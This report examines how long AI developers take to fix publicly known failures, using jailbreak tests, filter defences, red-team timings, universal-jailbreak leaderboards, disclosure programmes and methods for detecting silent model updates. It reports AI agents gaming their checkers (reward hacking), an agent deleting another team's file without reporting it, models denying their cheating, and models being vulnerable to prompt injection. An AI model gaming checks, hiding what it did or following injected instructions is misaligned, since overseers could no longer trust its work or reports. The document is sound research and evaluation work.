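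Chu and colleagues provide a partial substitute by running three popular jailbreaks on eight models from several developers. The prompts came from a website that, according to Shen and colleagues, stopped updating after May 2023. Meta released Llama 2 two months later and Llama 3 in April 2024. The three prompts succeeded between 13% and 20% of the time on Llama 2, at most 2% of the time on Llama 3, and never on Llama 3.1. Meta seems to have learned from attacks on ChatGPT within about a year.

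Llama 2 may never have been vulnerable to the three jailbreak prompts, in which case Meta had nothing to fix. It answered 31% of the same forbidden questions with no jailbreak, so the prompts made it more cautious. ChatGLM3 was clearly vulnerable. ZhipuAI released it in October 2023, about five months after the prompts became public, and they still worked on it between 65% and 93% of the time, compared with 38% for plain questions.

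Liu and colleagues also tested Meta's models, with mixed results. Researchers had published all three automated methods in 2023, after Llama 2 and before Llama 3. The small chat version of Llama 3 refused more attacks than its Llama 2 counterpart under two methods and fewer under the third. A developer that reliably fixed published failures should have improved on all three, though these methods are harder to block than a fixed list of prompts because they write new ones for each target.

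### How much a defence can learn from one example

The best reason to expect rivals to fix published failures quickly is that a repair can take very little information. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), some of whom worked at Anthropic, measured how well a defence performs after seeing only a few examples of an attack. For each of six types of jailbreak, they gave the defence as few as one successful example, then tested it on new attacks of the same type and on altered versions it had not seen.

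The most effective defence was a filter, a separate language model that reads each request before the main model does and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The researchers had another model write 1,000 variations of each type of attack from the examples, then trained the filter on these variations and on harmless requests. With one example of each type, the filter cut the success rate of new attacks of the same type by 99.6% and that of the altered versions by 93.6%. Both figures are averages over three protected models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, a small Llama 3 model from Meta and a small model from the French company Mistral.

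The variations accounted for much of the filter's effectiveness. Without them, attacks got past the same type of filter in about 12% of attempts, averaged over seen and altered attacks, compared with about 1.3% with all of them. The filter refused few additional harmless requests because the researchers set its threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged.

A simpler defence, in which a language model wrote text patterns to match known jailbreaks, did almost as well on familiar attacks but much worse on altered ones. After one example, it cut the success of same-type attacks more than 15-fold. OpenAI's November 2023 safeguard likewise stopped most known prompts but let many reworded ones through, although nobody outside the company knows how it worked.

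The researchers could put one kind of filter in front of models from three companies, which suggests that rivals can use the same approach. A rival still has to build its own defence, but it may need only one published example and a model that can write variations of it. It would not need to know what the first developer did. A year's delay is therefore hard to excuse on technical grounds, at least for the six types of attack in the experiment.

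The experiment doesn't measure how long any company takes to fix a published failure. Peng and colleagues assumed that a developer could recognise successful jailbreaks after the fact, and they noted that a real response also depends on spotting new attacks early and having procedures to update the system quickly. A company could build an effective filter in a day and still take months to notice the attack, test the change and deploy it. The researchers also chose the altered attacks in advance, and they acknowledged that attackers who knew how the defence worked might design new ones around it. They warned that the approach suits misuse that takes many interactions and may be inadequate where a single harmful answer could do great damage.

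### How long experts need to break a new model

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures how long its specialists need to find a universal jailbreak, which is closer to a measure of overall progress. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared two leading systems released six months apart. In tests of biological misuse, the specialists took 10 minutes to break the older system and more than seven hours to break the newer one, about 40 times as long.

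The type of attack is at least as informative as the time. The testers used an already public weakness against the older system but had to develop a new jailbreak for the newer one. A developer had therefore released a system that could withstand the public attacks the testers knew about, within six months of the release of another leading system that could not. This is the most favourable recent evidence for the view. The report attributes the improvement to added layers of protection, including real-time monitoring and faster repair of universal jailbreaks.

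The figure doesn't establish that a developer learned from a rival. The report calls the systems "Model A" and "Model B" and doesn't name their makers. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the change as one "between model generations", which suggests successive models but doesn't establish that one company made both. If one company did, the figure shows that company improving, but if two did, the newer system may have had strong protection all along, and the six months between releases would not be the time taken to fix a failure.

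The comparison also covers only two systems, and hours of expert work are a rough measure, as Davies (2025) acknowledged when he presented the institute's results in *State of Jailbreaks*. Davies, who leads part of this work, reported that his team develops more sophisticated attacks each time the defences improve. The 40-fold figure may therefore understate the improvement, because a team with unchanged methods might have needed more than seven hours on the newer system. It could also overstate how hard the newer system is to break, because once experts have found a universal jailbreak, other people can reuse it without spending seven hours.

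The averages also hide large differences between companies. Davies said his team took between about 30 minutes and about five hours to break the latest models, depending on the provider. The institute also reported that some very recent systems still fell to basic jailbreaks that anyone could find. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) reports a similar split among four developers. Davies attributed the gains mainly to targeted investment by companies rather than to more capable models.

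Protection also varies within a single model. Breaking one model's safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A published attack might therefore stop working in the field a developer defends and keep working elsewhere. A tester who checked only biology would then record a fix, even if the attack still worked for fraud.

The figures from 2026 don't show the time still rising. The institute's testers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying how well the final version worked. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, reports that the institute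 found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to launch. Some took only hours, although the testers had more access than an ordinary user. Six hours for cyber requests and seven for biological requests can't establish a trend in either direction, because the two are different problems. The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system covered by its 2025 report.

Much of this work also begins with a private warning. The AI Security Institute explains in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had tested more than 30 models since November 2023 and had mostly shared the results within government and with AI companies. Davies said his team found attacks on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and on Anthropic's classifiers, then reported them and worked with each company on repairs. Those repairs can be fast because the developer receives a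 working attack on its own product and has experts on hand to test the fix, advantages that a rival reading about the attack afterwards doesn't have.

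## The view that some developers stay exposed to well-known failures

Some companies' newest models are still vulnerable to attacks that have been public for a year or more, even though other companies already use defences that stop them. FAR.AI has the strongest evidence for this view. In July 2026 it ran the same jailbreaks on the flagship models of four developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, which FAR.AI's report calls SpaceXAI). Two of the models withstood every attack, and hundreds of them worked on each of the other two models. Giskard and Gray Swan, two companies that sell AI security products, have also found wide gaps between developers.

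### FAR.AI's test of four developers

FAR.AI's researchers built their attacks from 67 jailbreak techniques, such as kinds of role play and ways of disguising a request. They took most of these from published papers, code repositories and online forums. An attacker can combine several techniques, which allows more than 100 million valid combinations. The researchers tested 1,500 of them, all as static attacks. A program drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced tester put together the other 500 by hand.

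The *AI Security Leaderboard* explains that the researchers adapted most techniques rather than copying published prompts, because they expected companies to have patched the most widely circulated ones. FAR.AI therefore accepts part of the opposing view, that developers soon block well-known prompts, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-3.5 in 2023. The two sides disagree about whether developers also make their models resistant to the method behind a prompt.

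The researchers assembled 72 harmful requests in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They first tried each combination on eight requests per field and dropped it from any field where it worked on fewer than four. They tried the remaining combinations on 24 more requests, again requiring a 50% success rate, and then tried those that passed on the full set of 72, where the threshold for a universal jailbreak was 75%.

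Automated judges scored the answers. FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 answers by hand, and the judges agreed with the staff's labels on 89.0% of them. The judges counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of successful ones, so the totals below are more likely to be too low than too high.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 hand-built combinations | Cost to find one by random search |
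|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the hand-built combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. Hand-built and random attacks did best in the same fields, so the expert mostly found more ways into the same weak spots. Anthropic's and OpenAI's previous flagships, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also withstood all 1,500 combinations.

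A model that scores zero can still be insecure. GPT-5.5 withstood everything FAR.AI tried, but the AI Security Institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for it. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which cost much more to run, so its test shows only whether a model resists cheap, familiar methods.

### How FAR.AI estimated the cost

The figures of $58 and $278 are averages. FAR.AI divided its spending on random search against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which implies that it spent about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

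That method can't produce an estimate for a model with no successful jailbreaks, so the researchers used a statistical bound for Claude and GPT. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in every 1,000 would. An attacker would then have to try more than 300 combinations on average to find one that works. FAR.AI estimated that this search would cost over $14,000.

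FAR.AI also modelled a careful attacker who needs only one reliable jailbreak:

cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried × attempts per combination

This attacker tries each combination on eight requests and continues only with those that work at least half the time. Confirming each remaining combination takes 103 attempts, enough to distinguish a 75% success rate from an 85% one with reasonable confidence. The model also adjusts for near-duplicates, since ten versions of one trick give an attacker fewer options than ten different tricks.

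The estimated cost of breaking an AI model depends heavily on the method used. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber field at $24, using a simple average, but the careful-attacker model puts it at $206. FAR.AI's headline claim that costs vary more than a hundredfold compares a simple average with a statistical bound. If the careful-attacker model is used throughout, Claude and GPT cost at least 24 to 139 times as much to break as Grok and Gemini outside biology, depending on the AI model and field.

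The ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting FAR.AI tried. But the cost in dollars depends partly on what each company charges for its model, so a developer could raise its score by raising its prices. The share of combinations that work is a better measure for tracking a lag over time.

### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards applies to every leading model. It requires developers to deploy reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily found version of the tested jailbreaks reliably produces usable help with weapons or cyberattacks. The standard doesn't certify that a model is secure, but a model that fails it is vulnerable to attacks that other companies already defend against.

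Most safety benchmarks count failures whether or not anyone knows how to prevent them. The Minimal Standard covers only failures that at least one competitor has largely solved in a product on sale, using methods that competitor has described publicly. It therefore comes closer than anything else available to measuring which known methods a developer could have adopted but did not.

It also suggests a starting date. Anthropic described its classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers, in February 2025 and deployed them with Claude Opus 4 that May. OpenAI put layered defences around ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. When FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5 in the week of 13 July 2026, a description of one suitable defence had been public for about 17 months, and the defence had been in commercial use for about 14. The failures themselves could have been public for much longer, but FAR.AI withheld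 details of the attacks that worked, so outsiders can't look up when each technique was first published. Governments, developers and established security researchers can ask for the full version.

Seventeen months may be less damning than it sounds, because FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. A rival that began work when Anthropic published its description might only recently have finished. FAR.AI also argues that security is "a choice, not a limit of technology", which is hard to reconcile with such a long development time unless the rivals started late. The filter that Peng and colleagues tested was much easier to build than a full set of defences for a product with millions of users.

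The standard also favours the companies whose defences helped to define it. FAR.AI cites Anthropic and OpenAI as its examples of good practice, and both passed. The techniques came mainly from public sources, not from a list of what Claude and GPT already block, so the test isn't circular. But a standard that drew on Google's defences against other kinds of attack might have produced a different ranking.

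### One field repaired in Grok

FAR.AI tested Grok 4.3 about two weeks before Grok 4.5, allowing a comparison of two versions from a developer that did badly. Ten of the hand-built combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more. Random search also found more universal jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5.

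The judges could have exaggerated the improvement. They missed a third of the successes in biology, the highest share in any field. If they missed a third of every attack's successes, an attack that always worked would score only 67%, below the 75% threshold. The ten jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 show that the errors weren't that uniform, and the same judges scored both versions, so the improvement is probably real. But biology attacks may still work on Grok 4.5 more often than its score of zero suggests. Grok 4.5 was also allowed longer answers in the test, but FAR.AI estimated that the earlier limit could have cut short fewer than 0.1% of responses.

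In the comparison, xAI's lag differs by field. The company made a repair in biology at some point before it released Grok 4.5, but in July it had still not done so in chemistry, explosives, cyber, or the radiological and nuclear field. An average across all five would hide the improvement in biology.

Biology was also the field where every developer did best. Random search found no universal biology jailbreak on any of the four flagships, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI says developers have put most of their effort into preventing help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. For Grok 4.5, at least, that effort had not yet produced a comparable result on cyberattacks.

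### Documented jailbreaks in Phare V2

Giskard had found a similar split seven months earlier. Its *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) tested models from at least eight developers against jailbreaks that researchers had already documented. All of Anthropic's models resisted more than 75% of the time. Except for the new Gemini 3 Pro, Google's models resisted less than 50% of the time, and some as little as 27%.

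That exception suggests that Google had begun to catch up on documented attacks by December 2025. But Gemini 3 Pro then failed FAR.AI's persuasion test, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did badly on the leaderboard in July. Because the three tests used different attacks and requests, they don't show that Google's protection got worse, only that improvement on one set of published jailbreaks is weak evidence of improvement on the next.

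A model can also score well because of its limitations. Berenstein found that less capable models sometimes resisted encoded requests better, probably because they couldn't decode them, and that small models may fail to follow complicated role play. A tester who saw such a model resist a published attack might record that the developer had learned from it, even though the developer may have done nothing and its next, more capable model could be vulnerable.

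### Reward hacking and prompt injection

Gray Swan's tests cover failures that have more to do with how AI agents work than with what people ask them for. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, reports results on 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a task by exploiting its checker instead of doing what the user wanted. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant run five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

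The table combines figures from Gray Swan with others that the news site iAfrica reported.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
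| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Reward hacking was widely known by mid-2025. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (5 June 2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, described examples in models from several developers. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites METR for the claim that the behaviour became increasingly evident in early and mid-2025. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash still cheated in most runs about 18 months after METR's post.

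But Google's lag depends on which of its models a tester picks. With an endpoint of 10%, Gemini 4 Neon passes while Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which the tracker dates six days earlier, fails. Gemini 3.8 Flash is an older model from a different line. The lower rates on the newer models could come from a fix, or from differences in size and training unrelated to METR's findings. Without results on the same test for Google's June 2025 models, nobody can tell how much Google's models have improved.

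*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models the AI Security Institute tested on cyber tasks cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked. Reward hacking was therefore not confined to a few slow developers more than a year after METR's post. Cheating rates did vary widely on CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate at 11%, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%, Gemini and DeepSeek at 75%, and Grok at 78%.

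Claude ranks near the top of both benchmarks and Grok near the bottom. The results differ for OpenAI, whose models took the top places on Gray Swan's test. If CheatBench included any OpenAI model, that model must have cheated at least 39% of the time, or it would have ranked second. Either OpenAI's later models improved sharply or the two benchmarks measure different kinds of cheating. A developer could therefore have caught up on one benchmark while still lagging on the other.

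The order changes again for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while doing a task. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan found that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon were the most resistant. Attackers compromised them within 15 attacks 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, respectively. Anthropic's models were close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model, was the least resistant, at 94.3%.

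This failure was also public knowledge. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and attacks succeeded against every model. The competition results came out in March and the tracker in December, but the two used different designs, so Google's score can't be taken as a measure of progress over those nine months.

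In Gray Swan's tests of chemical and biological misuse, Google's newer models also did better than FAR.AI's July results might suggest. For chemical requests, a single jailbreak attempt succeeded 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon, compared with 1.4% against GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 15 attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time against Neon and 19% against Astra.

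### The testers' own interests

Giskard sells security tools for AI agents, and Gray Swan sells automated attack testing and software that protects models while they run. Both stand to gain when customers worry about unsafe models. That might lead them to exaggerate how vulnerable models are in general, but it gives them no obvious reason to favour one developer over another.

Testers' relationships with developers could skew the tests. Google DeepMind helped fund Phare, but most of Google's models did badly in it, so there is no sign that the funding improved their scores. Gray Swan has closer ties to developers. *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, from Gray Swan, offers leading developers test results to cite in their model cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper on Gray Swan's prompt-injection competition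 (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Google DeepMind and Anthropic also sponsored a competition that Gray Swan ran with the AI Security Institute.

According to iAfrica, Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes. It sensibly keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also means that outsiders can't check the scores. According to the tracker's list of changes, on 2 December Gray Swan added prompt-injection results for a version of Nvidia's Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", the name of one of its own products. The company is therefore scoring its own work on a benchmark that it designed, and the result appears next to that of the unprotected model, which came last.

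FAR.AI is a non-profit, but it has worked with companies it ranks. Its earlier persuasion tests had given OpenAI and Google some experience of its methods before July 2026, but only OpenAI's model did well.

### Slow learning or different priorities

These tests can show that a developer was exposed on a particular day, which puts a lower bound on the lag, but not that the developer is slow to learn. If xAI and Google were slow in general, they should trail in every field. But xAI clearly improved in biology while staying exposed in other fields, and Google's newest models led on prompt injection. This pattern better fits Berenstein's explanation that developers have different approaches and priorities.

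Some failures may persist because no developer knows how to fix them. Phare V2 compared leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with their predecessors from 18 months before, and found little or no improvement in resistance to hallucination, the tendency to state false things as fact. All three companies knew about the problem, so a long lag there doesn't show who learns fastest. Reward hacking seems easier to fix, though still not simple. GPT-6.2 Astra's score suggests that a developer can nearly eliminate it in ordinary tasks, but telling a model not to cheat isn't always enough. According to figures from MIRI, reward hacking occurred 80% of the time in one test, with or without "Please do not cheat" in the prompt. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that such instructions can sometimes keep cheating under control.

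Developers that remained exposed to jailbreaks probably knew about the attacks and the available defences. FAR.AI says anyone could find the building blocks of some successful attacks in about 15 minutes of searching, and competitors had described their defences publicly. They had probably put their effort elsewhere, started late or decided that stronger defences would block too many legitimate requests.

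People face the same risk whether a company is slow to fix a failure or unwilling to, so the measured lag doesn't depend on the reason. FAR.AI argues that someone refused by one model will try others, so the least protected model matters more than the typical one. A median lag of three months would offer little reassurance if one capable model stayed vulnerable for two years.

The reason does matter for deciding what might shorten the lag. The clearing house that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would help a company that hasn't heard of a failure or lacks working examples of it. It would do much less for a company that has read the same papers as its rivals and decided to wait. For that case, FAR.AI suggests that governments could buy only AI systems that meet its standard, and Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter hopes that public rankings will start a "race to the top".

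## The view that the dates needed to measure the lag are missing

On this view, outsiders can test whether an attack works on a rival's model today, but they can't tell when the rival learned of the attack or changed anything in response. Only the companies know those dates, and they rarely publish them. The argument is strong for the start of the lag, because many warnings are private. It is weaker for the end, because a tester who repeats an attack often enough can find out without the developer's help when it stopped working.

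### When a rival first hears of a failure

Many testers warn developers before they publish. Giskard withheld the jailbreak results of its *Phare LLM Benchmark* until 5 July 2025 to give the developers notice. It announced the end of the notice period but not its start, so readers can't tell whether Google or Mistral had a week's warning or a month's. The AI Security Institute likewise shared most of its early results only with governments and AI companies.

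The length of the warning can also depend on the kind of failure. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce, an independent evaluator of AI systems, gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, including universal jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The policy puts most other problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category. Publication is therefore a poor starting date for measuring the lag on the most dangerous jailbreaks, because the affected developers have probably known about them for some time.

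Other failures are reported to only one developer. Companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, and many require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Barton-Cooper and Gleave, writing in August 2026, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks, with very different terms.

| Programme | Who can take part | What the finder may publish | Can the finder tell another developer? |
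|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear bounty | Accepted applicants | Nothing without consent | Unclear |
| Anthropic, bounty for the same fields | Accepted applicants | Nothing without consent, even after a fix | Unclear |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Anyone, unpaid and without an NDA | The findings, once the finder has agreed the timing with Anthropic | Yes |

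If a researcher finds a jailbreak that works on both companies' models and submits it to one company's bounty, the other company may never hear of it. The other company's lag has then not begun, however long its users remain exposed. If it later finds the failure independently and improves its model, the improvement would look like a response to a disclosure it never received. Anthropic's cyber programme avoids this problem because the finder is free to tell everyone, but it covers only one type of jailbreak on one model.

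Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI excluded jailbreaks from any vulnerability reporting programmes they had. xAI directed people to a safety email address instead. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

That reply confirms that the message arrived, but not that anyone at xAI read it. About nine months later, FAR.AI found dozens of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5, including some for chemical weapons. If one of them was the jailbreak Barton-Cooper had reported, xAI's lag was already at least 255 days, counting from the end of October. But neither he nor FAR.AI has published enough detail for an outsider to check whether it was. Even the start date was private until he wrote about it, and he gave only the month.

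Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and relies on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. The filter that Peng and colleagues built from one example of each attack supports this reply, at least for the types of attack in that experiment. Google's argument is more plausible when the goal is to make a model resist attacks that nobody has yet devised.

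The dispute affects the dates less than it seems to, because even a company that needs a year to fix a jailbreak can record when it received the report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's tools and found that users could mark an answer as unsafe but could not describe the method used to get it. Users also got no acknowledgement and could not track their reports. As a result, nobody outside Google can establish when it learned of a jailbreak reported this way.

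Companies also warn each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among member firms including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use the agreement heavily and to publish how much they use it. Without that information, a comparison that starts every company's lag at publication could make members look faster than they are. If a researcher published a failure in June, a member that was privately warned in March and fixed it in June would seem to have taken no time, while a non-member that first heard of it in June would look slow.

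A tester who doesn't know the start date can still calculate the range of possible lags. Suppose a researcher found a failure on 1 February and published it on 1 May, and a rival could have heard about it at any time in between. Tests found the same failure in the rival's model on 1 July but not on 1 October. The shortest possible lag runs from 1 May to 1 July, or 61 days, and the longest from 1 February to 1 October, or 242 days. More frequent tests would narrow the range, but even daily tests would leave 89 days of uncertainty about the start date.

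If the tester counts only from publication, the start date is certain. The lag from publication, between 61 and 153 days in the example, measures how long the rival left a publicly known failure in place, but not how fast it responded to a warning.

### Fixes that nobody announces

When a developer fixes a model without announcing it, outsiders aren't given a date for the fix. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, checked how much nine developers disclose about changes to models that customers use through an API. The developers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek.

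| What outsiders get | Developers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Release notes or a changelog | 8 |
| Documentation of a fixed version that customers can request | 5 |
| A list of which version each general name points to | 2 |
| Release notes that flag changes relevant to safety | 2 |
| A way to verify that the model in use is the one in the safety report | 0 |

The developers documented new models and prices much more thoroughly than changes to existing models. Seven of the nine developers published numerical safety results, so they were clearly testing for safety, but customers could not confirm that the results applied to the system answering their requests.

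Part of the problem is that a developer can keep the same general name for different versions of a model, as OpenAI did when it switched GPT-3.5 versions in 2024. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months, so a tester who attacked it at the beginning and end of that period would have tested different models. DeepSeek published the changes, so the tester could match each result to a release. If a developer publishes no such history, the tester can record only the date of each test.

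Even when a model's version number stays the same, its developer can change the system around it by adding a filter, rewriting the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request) or sending some requests to a different model. Any of these changes could stop a jailbreak. The same model can also have different protections on different services. By default, Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own interface doesn't use. None of the seven developers with both a chatbot and a programming interface disclosed which dated version the chatbot was running.

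One person scored the developers, although a co-author then checked the evidence behind each score. The results cover only what developers had made public at one point in time. Developers may keep detailed internal records of every change, in which case the dates exist but outsiders cannot see them.

### How outsiders detect a hidden change

A tester can find some hidden changes by sending the same prompts before and after a suspected change and comparing the answers. Language models generate text partly at random, so a single different answer doesn't show that the model changed. The tester has to compare how often the model gives each possible answer before and after.

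Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a method that needs only the text of the answers:

1. The tester fixes a set of prompts and settings. In the main simulations, this was 25 short passages from Wikipedia for the model to continue, with answers of up to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words).
2. The tester collects an average of ten answers per prompt, then collects the same number again later.
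3. A program compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token. This count is their similarity.
4. The program calculates the distance between the old and new samples.
5. It shuffles all the answers into two random groups many times and recalculates the distance each time. If few of the shuffled distances are as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

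The distance in step 4 is

distance = S(old, old) + S(new, new) − 2 × S(old, new)

where S is the average similarity of pairs drawn from the two samples named. Suppose a model answers a question with "yes" 80% of the time and "no" otherwise, and later says "yes" only 30% of the time. Two old answers match with probability 0.68, two new ones with probability 0.58, and an old and a new one with probability 0.38. The distance is 0.68 + 0.58 − 0.76 = 0.50. If the model had not changed, the distance would be zero, apart from sampling error.

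In simulations, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that someone had compressed a model to make it cheaper to run or had watermarked its output. In the summer of 2024 the researchers applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the models Meta had released, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

The same procedure can compare a service with itself over time, but repeating it produces false alarms. At the 5% significance level used in the simulations, a weekly test would flag an unchanged model between two and three times a year. Ordinary differences in how companies run a model can also distort the results. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found large distances between copies of the same model, even from a reputable provider, and little power to detect compression in smaller models.

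Newer methods make constant monitoring affordable. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends a model the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, along with the probabilities of the model's most likely tokens. Those probabilities contain far more information than the token. The test could detect a single step of additional training, and running it hourly would cost about 14 cents a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. But only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities.

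The researchers monitored 189 services from ten providers over more than four months. To limit false alarms, they flagged a change only when the distance was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They found none on the 19 OpenAI services and one on the 14 xAI services. This is evidence against the idea that leading developers constantly alter their dated models in secret, although the OpenAI models that return probabilities are not its newest. When the researchers asked providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details.

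*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that does not need probabilities. It uses short prompts for which two or more first words are about equally likely. With the randomness setting at its minimum, most prompts produce the same first word every time, but these produce different ones. A tiny change to the model usually makes one word more likely than the others, and the model then gives that word every time. The researchers found such prompts by sending random inputs three times each and keeping those with varying answers. They then collected 50 reference answers to each of five prompts and three new answers each day.

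Over 23 days of monitoring 53 services, researchers found lasting changes in eight. Only one was directly confirmed by a public changelog, which showed that the provider Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one. The other seven might be unannounced changes or false positives, and outsiders have no independent record to check them against.

### Why a detected change doesn't date a fix

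None of these methods can show that a change was a fix for a particular failure. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues acknowledge that theirs can't distinguish an update to the model from a change in the computers that run it. Some changes are mistakes. In 2025 faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified the cause, and at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A tester who detected the change with a monitor could not have known from that alone whether Anthropic had repaired a jailbreak or broken something.

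The probes can also miss a real fix. A filter that blocks only dangerous requests would not change the answer to "x", and much of the recent improvement in resistance to jailbreaks has come from separate filters. The method would detect many changes unrelated to safety but miss the type of repair that matters most for measuring the lag.

A provider could also try to deceive the monitor. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers a provider that recognises test prompts and sends them to the genuine model while other users get a substitute. The paper therefore uses prompts meant to look like ordinary traffic. A tester can't easily do that with a jailbreak, because the test only works if the request is harmful.

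Change detection is more useful as a signal to rerun the attack. Suppose a jailbreak worked on 1 March and failed on 1 September, which places the fix within a period of 184 days. If a daily probe detected a change on 10 June, the tester could repeat the attack the next day. The period would shrink to 102 days if the attack failed and 82 days if it worked. A small weekly test of the jailbreak itself would be better still, placing the fix within seven days whether it was in the model or in a filter.

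Regular attack tests therefore largely answer the complaint about the end date. They don't show when the developer started work or what it changed, but the lag as defined here ends with a measured improvement, and outsiders can do the measuring. Getting permission to run the tests is the harder problem. Six of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's study had terms that ban benchmarking or restrict competitive use in ways that could cover benchmarking. Sending harmful requests also breaks developers' usage policies, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, and legal protection for good-faith researchers may not extend to jailbreaks.

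### Records that would supply the dates

The clearing house that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose could supply both dates. It would warn all the developers at once, so their lags would start on the same day. It would also grade each jailbreak by a common standard, which would reduce arguments over which cases count. Gleave says that companies now listen to FAR.AI's reports but dispute how severe the reported problems are and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards.

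A published average time-to-fix for each model could repeat the error of leaving out unfixed cases, so the clearing house should also report how many jailbreaks remain open and for how long. It should say whether each date comes from the company's own statement or from a retest.

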